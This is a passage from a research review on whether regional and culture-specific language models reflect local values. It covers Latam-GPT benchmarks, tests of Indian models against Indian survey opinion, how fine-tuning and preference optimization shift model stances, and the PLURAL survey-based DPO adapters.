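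The new corpus, at nearly 300 billion tokens, is about a thousand times the size of Latxa's first corpus. But Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the new text adds only about 2%. Some of the new text is also not regional. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes "a significant portion" of it as coming directly from Latin American countries.

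CENIA published no test results with the weights, so Araujo (2026) ran independent tests in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. Two of them, the mostly machine-generated CHOCLO and the human-reviewed Trueque, cover Latin American culture and come from the Latam-GPT project. A small OpenAI model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions in Spanish.

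| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: regional culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The fairest comparison is with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model. Latam-GPT scored about 2 points higher on CHOCLO, a difference too consistent over 100,000 questions to be chance. Its gain on Trueque could easily be chance, because that test has only 500 questions. But Latam-GPT scored 16 points lower on academic questions and 10 points lower on school mathematics.

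Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new text. But CENIA and Meta also fine-tuned the base model differently, and CENIA has not released its version from before fine-tuning, so nobody outside the project can tell which stage caused the damage.

A second regional model did no better. Karmim and colleagues wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about 20 Latin American countries, including one on the day of the month when Argentines eat gnocchi (the 29th). PatagonIA, a 2026 model specialised in Chilean Spanish, correctly answered 82.0% of the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America when asked in Spanish. Two non-regional models, GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-medium, scored 81.5% and 83.9%. Every model tested did better on a matching set of questions about Spain, on which PatagonIA scored 86.9%.

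All these questions concern facts, so the scores reveal little about the values in the models' advice.

### Testing Indian models against Indian opinion

The best evidence on values comes from India, where several companies and universities have built models for Indian languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with six global ones. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have 7 to 24 billion weights. The global models were GPT-4o and five open models of similar size to the Indian ones, including some that the Indian developers had built on.

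The researchers tested values in two ways. They placed each model on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking its ten survey items 100 times each, and they compared the models' answers with Indian and American opinion on 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. To test customs, they used 46 Indian and 20 American questions from a quiz called CulturalBench, and several dozen etiquette scenarios from a dataset called NormAd, 29 of them Indian. One NormAd scenario asks whether a guest in India may pass the salt with her left hand. (She should use her right hand or both.)

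No model was in India's quarter of the map. When the researchers named no country in the prompt, the average American's survey answers were closer to India's position on the map than the answers of any model built for Indians.

This does not mean that the Indian models answer like Americans, because a model can be far from both countries. Some were close to India on one axis and far from it on the other. Still, the comparison is an easy test, and all six models failed it under plain prompting. Sarvam-M passed with some other prompts, but Mistral-3.1, the French model it is based on, was even closer to India.

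For the 94 opinion questions, Agarwal and colleagues defined a cultural alignment differential (CAD):

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

Sim is Durmus and colleagues' similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. A positive CAD means the model's answers are closer to those of Indians, and a negative CAD means they are closer to those of Americans. The researchers kept only questions on which the two publics clearly differ, with a similarity of 0.6 or less.

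The publics differ more on some of these questions than on others, which limits how far a model can lean. No model can be closer to one public than to the other by more than the distance between the two publics. Dividing by that distance gives the normalised differential:

nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

A model that answered exactly like Indians would score +1, and one that answered exactly like Americans would score −1. One of the questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

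| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

These rounded shares give Sarvam-M a distance of about 0.77 from the Indian public and 0.41 from the American public, where 1 is the largest possible distance. The CAD is 0.41 − 0.77 = −0.36. The two publics are 0.52 apart, so the nCAD is −0.36 / 0.52, or about −0.7.

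The example also shows two weaknesses of the measure. Nearly a fifth of Indian respondents refused to answer, which widens the gap, although few people would want an assistant to refuse that often. Sarvam-M also puts almost all its weight on one option, which brings it closer to whichever public chose that option more often. Some of the measured American lean therefore comes from the narrow range of answers that models give.

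Across all 94 questions, no model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. Sarvam-M had an average nCAD of −0.22, a stronger American lean than Mistral-3.1's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards American opinion, as did all the global models tested. GPT-4o was left out because the method needs a model's raw probabilities. The other three Indian models were near zero, which could reflect either balance or a weak model choosing almost at random. Two of them, Airavata and Gajendra, scored close to chance on the etiquette scenarios.

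Asking in Hindi, or telling the model to answer as an average person in India, had little effect on the Indian models, changing their nCAD by an average of 0.06 or less. Telling the global models to answer as an Indian moved them about 20% closer to India on the map, but the same instruction moved the Indian models only 6% closer. Regional training may have made the Indian models less responsive to such instructions.

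### Comparing each Indian model with its base

The most informative results compare an Indian model with the global model underneath it, because that comes closest to isolating the effect of the regional training. On CulturalBench, accuracy changed as follows:

| Global model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama-2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
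| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral-3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta gained on Indian questions, but with 46 questions, a change of 2 or 3 points amounts to about one question. The change is statistically significant only because the researchers asked each question 120 times. Gajendra's loss of 12 points is harder to dismiss, as is Sarvam-M's result on the Indian etiquette scenarios, where accuracy fell from 61% to 35% when the prompt gave only the country. For example, Mistral-3.1 answers correctly about passing the salt with the left hand, while Sarvam-M answers incorrectly.

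Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian models with the versions that Meta, Google or Mistral had fine-tuned as assistants, although Indian developers often start from a base model with no fine-tuning. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because fine-tuning a model as an assistant adds no new facts. But it may well change which values the model expresses, so a difference between Sarvam-M and Mistral-3.1 need not come from the Indian data.

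Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the problem appears in ordinary use. They had 115 Indians write three short essays, on a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom.

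In another condition, the researchers told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user. All its first suggestions were then Indian, but its descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to those of unaided Indians than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 versus 0.559 on a measure of similarity in meaning).

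*Fluent but Foreign* covers one country and mostly small models, and none of the Indian models has more than 24 billion weights. Results from elsewhere are similar. The Polish and Chinese models in Czolgowski and Iyasele's experiment did not favour their home countries, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models leaned towards rich countries' values regardless of where they came from.

Improving a model's language skills does not reliably bring its values closer to those of the language's speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with World Values Survey data. Among Google's Gemma models, those that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better, but successive OpenAI models showed no such pattern. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural alignment better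 than its language ability did.

### Changes inside the model

Training a model on text in another language affects even how it represents English words. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with 310 million weights each, all with the same design and training recipe. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

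A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, like the coordinates of a point in space. The researchers wanted to know where English concepts fall between pairs of opposites, for example whether "wedding dress" is closer to "red" or to "white". Separately trained models arrange their spaces differently, so the researchers first rotated one model's space to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured how differently the two models placed 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts, such as "individual" to "collective".

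Two English-only models also disagree somewhat, because training starts from random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted that ordinary disagreement:

effect = disagreement(English-only, bilingual) − average disagreement(English-only, English-only)

An effect above zero means that learning the second language changed the English concepts by more than chance normally does. The effect was above zero for all eight languages under all four sets of controls, although the estimates for some languages were uncertain. In the strictest comparison, where both models trained on the same amount of English from different documents, the median effect was 0.18.

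Regional text can therefore change the associations a model might draw on when answering questions about marriage or authority. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not ask the models any questions, so nobody knows whether the changes would have altered their answers. The effect was largest in the middle layers of the network and shrank towards the final layers, which produce the output. The same concept could also move towards either end of a contrast depending on the second language, and the researchers did not compare these movements with the views of that language's speakers. The second language made up half of the bilingual models' training, a far larger share than the regional text added to a model like Latam-GPT.

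### Why values may not follow the text

Agarwal and colleagues blame the data, because the Indian models' technical reports showed that almost all of them relied on fine-tuning data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the original pretraining corpus. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction sets and added little native Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. A translated reply about whether to move out of the family home still gives an American answer, but in Hindi. *Fluent but Foreign* is therefore mainly evidence against adapting models with translated or small datasets, and much weaker evidence against training them on large amounts of native text.

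But translation cannot be the whole explanation. Aya-Expanse, whose training data includes a lot of text originally written in many languages, also leaned towards American opinion. That could be because global web text dominated its pretraining. If so, a regional model gets most of its values from its base model, and adding 2% more text will not change them much. Sarvam-M and its French base model were both relatively close to India on the map, which fits this explanation.

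Krutrim-2 does not fit this explanation so well. As far as Agarwal and colleagues can tell, an Indian company pretrained it from scratch, yet it still leans strongly towards American opinion. Nguyen and Ahmad's Chinese models also fit poorly, since those they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, along with the American ones. However, pretraining a model at home does not guarantee that the text is local, because training from scratch takes trillions of tokens and much of the available text is in English.

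Even an entirely local corpus might not contain the values that surveys measure. Latam-GPT's text covers gastronomy, geography and the hard sciences, and an encyclopedia entry on a Peruvian dessert doesn't show what Peruvians think about divorce. Novels, sermons and advice columns convey far more about values, but a model trained to predict the next word learns what any of their characters or authors might say, without learning whose views to express when a user asks for advice. The people who write books and websites also differ from the people whom survey teams interview at home. In a country where many adults rarely write for publication, a model that perfectly matched the national corpus could still represent the public's values poorly.

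The remaining explanation is that later training overrides what the model learned in pretraining. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports that Adilazuarda and colleagues describe a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural content declines sharply in the fine-tuning, alignment and reasoning stages. A developer might spend months on regional pretraining and then fine-tune the model on English examples, or on replies from a model that already has the usual bias. AMALIA's fine-tuning data, for instance, includes a set of machine-written instructions with 26 million tokens in English and 11 million in Portuguese.

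This explanation would account for Krutrim-2 and is the easiest to test. A developer could give one model the same survey questions before regional pretraining, after it, and again after fine-tuning. If the model's answers moved closer to the local public's after pretraining and then moved back after fine-tuning, the regional text would have worked and the fine-tuning would have undone its effect. *Fluent but Foreign* compares finished models, so it cannot show whether this happened. Outsiders cannot run the test on Latam-GPT until CENIA releases the intermediate version.

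## At which stage of training are a model's values set?

The best evidence so far suggests that a model's values are set during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although pretraining seems to limit what fine-tuning can do. Timing matters to a developer with little cultural data because later training may override data added too early, and data added too late may be too weak to shift a model that already favors other values.

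*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the stances of several general-purpose models at points during fine-tuning. The study resembles the test that outsiders cannot yet run on Latam-GPT, but it starts only after pretraining.

### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

The researchers took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, religion and family. A model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates over each topic's questions to get the model's stance on it. When two of them checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. The method measures the stances a model expresses in ordinary prose, but it does not compare them with the views of any country's public.

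They started from four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 3 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

Fine-tuning the same base model on different datasets produced different stances. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the neutral share of answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The WildChat shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps, but that was about when the researchers first measured it, so the change may have come sooner.

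These stances reflected the training data. Of the WildChat conversations that touched on the 11 topics, 72% were neutral, mostly because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a side. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. The people who assembled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to pass on a view of immigration. The machine-translated instruction sets behind several Indian models could also have contained stances unintentionally.

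### Why ordinary preference data changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They used DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback), and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. The models' stances on abortion barely changed. The researchers call the effect generally minimal, which is a little too strong, because SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points in one run. Still, most shifts were much smaller than the one WildChat caused.

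The DPO objective helps to explain why. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = − average of log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people chose (the winner) and y_l is the one they rejected (the loser). π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability given by a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was after SFT. The first fraction measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since this stage began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference between their logarithms into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the chosen answer wins.

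At the start, the model and its reference copy are identical. Both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in logarithms becomes 0.69 − (−0.69), or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value Bhatia and colleagues used, σ(0.139) is about 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63.

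The factor β sets how much a given change counts. A large β should keep the model close to the reference copy, because a smaller change then brings the loss near its minimum. But Bhatia and colleagues report that larger values of β allow larger shifts in stance.

Only the difference between the two answers affects the loss. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home, and both candidate answers tell her to do what suits her own life. The annotator picks the one with clearer paragraphs. A change that made the model twice as likely to write each answer would double both fractions, add 0.69 to both logarithms and leave the difference unchanged. Strengthening or weakening the shared advice therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and the model mainly learns to write clearer paragraphs. If the rejected answer had said that children should look after their parents at home, the same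 choice would also have taught the model to give less weight to family duty.

A pair's value gap is the difference in expressed values between the chosen and the rejected answer. Bhatia and colleagues measured it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities and found it very small for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they asked one model for several independent replies.

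### Widening the value gap on purpose

To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large gap between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. They collected 9,453 prompts and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other, the opposing answer was always chosen.

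The table gives results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that took the favoured stance.

| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
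| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

Preference optimization can greatly change a model's stances when the chosen and rejected answers express different values. DPO produced large shifts on all four topics, while PPO produced small ones, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to a penalty in PPO's objective for moving away from the SFT model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. SimPO does not use the SFT model as a reference, but it stops training the model to favor the chosen answer once that answer is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

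The differences between the methods may be partly due to the training settings. Bhatia and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 20 times that of the other two. PPO's smaller effect also depended on the starting point. In the tables for models first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and DPO by 26. But those tables give identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models on every topic, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

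They also argue that DPO mostly amplifies a stance the model already has and only partly moves the model towards one it lacks. The immigration results fit this, but on abortion DPO moved the model 90 points towards opposition and slightly less towards support.

Family values, the topic closest to cultural work, gave the least clear result. When DPO favoured traditional views of the family, the share of supportive answers rose by 18 points and the share of opposing answers by 20. GPT-4o classified each answer by whether it supported "family and relationship values", and a defence of the traditional family could reasonably count as support.

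### Reversing an existing leaning

Most regional developers start from a model that already leans one way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to undo such a leaning, using American political parties instead of countries. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the mix of answers from all Republican to all Democratic.

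A majority in the data became a larger majority in the finished models' answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought all eleven copies back to the middle. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the copies with extreme leanings needed data in which the opposing party had a clear majority.

Restoring a leaning that later training had reversed was also easier than introducing a new one. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Democratic-leaning models on Republican answers. In models that had leaned Republican after their first round of training and Democratic after two more, this flipped 83% of the Democratic answers, compared with 28% in models that had leaned Democratic from the first round. After only one more round instead of two, the difference was much smaller, at 37% against 26%.

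### How far pretraining limits later stages

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining aside, and experiments that include it have not settled how much it matters for cultural values.

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) made an early attempt to trace shifts in a model's values. They used mT5, a family of small multilingual models that predict missing words, and turned World Values Survey questions into 237 statements with a gap. One was about whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work. They tested the model in 13 languages before and after training it on a few thousand more sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. They called this fine-tuning, but the task was the same as in pretraining, so it was closer to continued pretraining.

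Many answers changed, up to 43% in some combinations, but only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. The amount of text mattered more than its language or source. The answers often moved slightly closer to those of the surveyed publics but still matched them poorly. Any further training might therefore have caused much of the change in answers. A developer who wants to attribute a shift in values to regional text should also train a control model on the same amount of unrelated text.

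Comparisons between countries' models have a different weakness. If the models differ in both pretraining and refinement with human feedback, comparing them cannot show how much each stage contributed to their values. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models put "Autonomy" first while Chinese models favoured "Harmony". They plausibly attribute this to "cultural imprinting" at both stages. The result also fits poorly with Nguyen and Ahmad's map, where Chinese and American models fell in the same half.

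*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances of OLMo 3, an open model with published data for most of its training stages, on eight policy issues with the stances in its training documents. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, generally to the left. The correlation between data and model was about 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. But the documents at every stage leaned the same way, so these correlations cannot show which stage produced the model's lean.

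*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. Reward models score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers usually build them from existing language models. When the researchers had reward models score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

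Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it, and models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two. By comparison, Meta's Community Alignment dataset averages about 47,000 comparisons per country. Christian and colleagues tested only single words and two kinds of value, so 100,000 pairs is a rough guide at best.

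The cleanest way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to swap the fine-tuning data between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on their own instruction datasets and on each other's, then tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This result may not carry over to values. To test that, researchers could take one base model with heavy regional pretraining and one without, fine-tune each separately on local and on imported examples, and compare the values of all four resulting models with those of the local public.

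There is little evidence from the largest models. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the released models. The two sets behaved similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and moral dilemmas. The team therefore attributes the models' behavior to pretraining and SFT together, without separating their effects, and warns against assuming that other companies' models work the same way.

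### Where to put cultural data

For most developers, the SFT examples are the best place to start. Local people should write as many of them as possible, and these examples should replace translated ones rather than be added to a much larger set of them. Ideally, they go into the first round of SFT on a base model, because Liu and colleagues easily restored a leaning that later training had reversed. A developer with access only to a finished chat model can still shift its values with another round of SFT, but should not follow that with a general-purpose round in English.

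Training examples on neutral subjects need checking too. Liu and colleagues took models with a known leaning, had them answer 5,000 ordinary test questions (in one case school mathematics problems), and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leaning in every combination the researchers tried. A regional developer who saves money by using an American model to write mathematics examples may therefore import some of that model's values.

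Preference data is worth paying for only if the candidate answers differ on something that matters locally. Before hiring annotators, a developer can check this cheaply by measuring the value gap on a few hundred pairs. If the gap is small, the developer should get more varied candidates, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Regional pretraining is harder to justify as a way to change values, though a model may need it to learn the language. Choosing a different base model costs far less. A developer can ask several candidates the same survey questions, briefly train each with SFT on the same local examples, and build on the one whose answers end up closest to those of the public it will serve.

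## How does culture-specific fine-tuning work, and does it beat a prompt?

To fine-tune a model for specific cultures, a developer chooses a source of values, turns it into training examples, trains a LoRA adapter for each culture or one joint model for all of them, and tests the result. In the best-documented experiment, separate adapters moved a small model closer to the values of the countries they targeted. But most of the shift seems to have been the same for every country, and the experiment did not compare the adapters with the best available prompts.

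### Fifty survey questions, reworded

*CultureLLM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early and very cheap attempt to train on survey answers. The researchers picked 50 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and treated each culture's average answer as the correct one. Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so they had GPT-4 reword the questions but kept the answers fixed. GPT-4 first rephrased each question, a filter removed any rephrasings whose meaning had changed, and GPT-4 then suggested synonyms for individual words. Five rephrasings of each question, with two versions of each rephrasing, gave 500 new examples.

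Keeping the answers fixed prevented GPT-4 from inventing opinions. But rewording adds no information about a culture, so each model still learned only 50 opinions, some of them garbled. One printed example changes the goal of making one's parents proud to the hope "to bring vanity to my parents".

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at about $6 each. They also trained a joint model, CultureLLM-One, which relied on an opening instruction such as "You are an Arabic chatbot" to tell the cultures apart. They defined cultures by language, so "Arabic culture" was the average of Jordan and Iraq. The nine separate models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average, but nearly all the tests involved detecting hate speech, offensive language, spam or similar content. A model can get better at that without giving advice that reflects Jordanian values.

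### Which survey answers count as values

Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL, a much larger dataset, in July 2026. It starts from individuals' answers to the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), so it keeps disagreements that a national average would hide. The survey covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries.

They first sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept only those about what people ought to do or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They left out questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services, because the answers don't indicate what an assistant should recommend. The distinction is not always clear, and two researchers who labelled the groups separately agreed on 80% of them. After discussion, 41 groups remained.

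Processing every respondent would have cost too much, so Agarwal and colleagues sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Zimbabwe, Sweden and the United States. Each sample matches its country on sex, age and education, but with only 100 people, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about 10 percentage points.

### How one answer becomes a training example

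Each DPO training example needs a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, which Agarwal and colleagues call a triplet. They produced triplets in two stages. In the first, a model receives one person's demographic profile and their answers to one group of questions. It then writes five questions that this person might ask an AI system, each with an answer the person would prefer and one they would reject. It must invent specific situations and argue strongly for both sides. In the second stage, a model expands each short answer to the length of a normal chatbot reply. Agarwal and colleagues split the work among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 so that no single model's habits would dominate.

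One triplet belongs to a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The survey asks whether people have joined, might join or would never join an unofficial strike, and she presumably answered "never".

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Survey answer (inferred) | Would never join an unofficial strike |
| Question to the AI | Co-workers want to strike over safety after two accidents this month. She fears for her job. What should she do? |
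| Preferred answer | Stay out, protect her job and family, and report the dangers through official channels |
| Rejected answer | Organise with her co-workers, because managers cannot fire everyone and will have to listen |

The two answers recommend opposite actions, so the pair has the wide value gap that preference optimization needs. But a model generated all the reasons given in the answers. The woman might distrust unions, fear the police or think strikes are wrong, and the survey did not record her reasons.

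People who agree on an answer often have different reasons for it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant from Singapore and one from China who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, one out of concern for accuracy and the other for public order. The study also found that people's answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PLURAL also has to get from survey answers to advice, though it may lose less in doing so because the IVS questions are more specific than that questionnaire.

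The models also filled gaps with stereotypes. In one triplet, an Indian man over 60 with little schooling grows rice in his family's village, although, according to his survey profile, he lives in a city of at least 100,000 people. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 random triplets and judged 98% faithful to the survey answers. They also found generated text that mentioned a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal.

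Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 triplets, but multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five triplets per group gives 410,000. They used only English text so that training would pick up values rather than differences in wording, but they did not test whether the values carry over when someone writes in Hindi or Portuguese.

### Do the differences between people survive?

Turning survey answers into prose could erase the differences that the survey recorded. To check, Agarwal and colleagues took 500 people from five countries and used a text-embedding model to convert each person's preferred and rejected answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. They represented each person by the average difference between the two. A simple classifier identified a person's country from these differences 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20%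 for random guessing. Most of the contrast between countries therefore remained, though local details that appear in only one of the two answers may have helped the classifier.

To compare differences within a country, the paper measured how far apart each pair of compatriots was in the survey and in the triplets. The two sets of distances had almost the same distribution. However, the paper divided each set by its own average, so the check could not have detected whether all differences had shrunk by the same proportion. It also could not show whether the same people disagreed in the survey and in the triplets.

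### Training and testing the adapters

Agarwal and colleagues trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They trained each adapter with DPO on a single GPU, making one pass through about 18,000 triplets from that country. The Brazilian adapter did as well as the original model on a general knowledge test.

A test built from the IVS would have rewarded an adapter for memorising the survey, so they used GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership published in 2004. It surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers and gave 62 societies scores from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as how much people reward performance, accept unequal power or plan ahead. A matching benchmark for language models has 900 dilemmas, 100 for each dimension. One asks whether to give employees equal bonuses or bonuses based on merit. GPT-5 Mini rated each answer from 1 to 7, and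 the researchers compared the averages with the country's scores:

error = average over the nine dimensions of | model's mean score − country's score |

Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. The 27.7% was measured against the untrained model and a neutral prompt, although the paper's abstract presents it as a gain over strong baselines.

Two prompts did much worse than training. Telling the model that the user was from the country, and that it could take this into account, reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance. Agarwal and colleagues also tried putting the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt. This often did no better than the neutral prompt, even though it gave the model the scores it was supposed to match. A model with only 8 billion weights may be bad at turning a list of scores into advice, and a larger one might do better.

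Adapters trained on Community Alignment, Meta's dataset of real people's choices, helped moderately for India and not at all for Brazil, despite having more examples in both cases. This is probably because people choose between replies for many reasons besides values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons PRISM participants gave for their ratings in conversations about values and controversial topics, and found that 56% of the comments mentioned helpfulness and only 11% mentioned values.

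For India, Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the survey answers mattered or whether any model-written text about Indians would work as well. They ran the same two-stage process on invented personas from the PersonaHub collection.

| Training data for India | Examples | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.304 | |
| Invented personas | about 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, part | 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
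| PLURAL, all | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Real survey answers clearly beat invented personas. The comparison may slightly overstate the difference, because the researchers found the personas by searching for the string "india", which also occurs in "Indiana".

The gains were smaller on two Qwen2.5 models. With the same settings, Brazilian adapters reduced their error by 6% to 7%, which was still better than any of the prompts.

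### How much of the gain is specific to a country?

The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are on average 0.494 apart on the same measure. The five adapters are 0.089 apart, so they reproduce only 18% of the differences between countries.

These figures imply that most of the gain had little to do with the target country. Training reduced the Indian error from 1.304 to 0.943. If another country's adapter is 0.089 away from the Indian one, then by the triangle inequality it is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032 away from India's profile. It would therefore achieve at least 0.272 of the 0.361 improvement, or about three quarters, without training on any Indian answers. That minimum would be lower if the Indian adapter is further from the others than adapters are from each other on average.

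The adapters may all have moved away from an American default towards something like a world average. They may also have learned to take firm positions, since every training answer does. The countries' scores come from a questionnaire while the model's come from GPT-5 Mini's ratings, so some of the error may reflect a mismatch between the two scales. Training could reduce that part of the error without bringing the model's values any closer to India's. Scoring every adapter against every country would help to separate the gain shared by all the adapters from the gain specific to each country.

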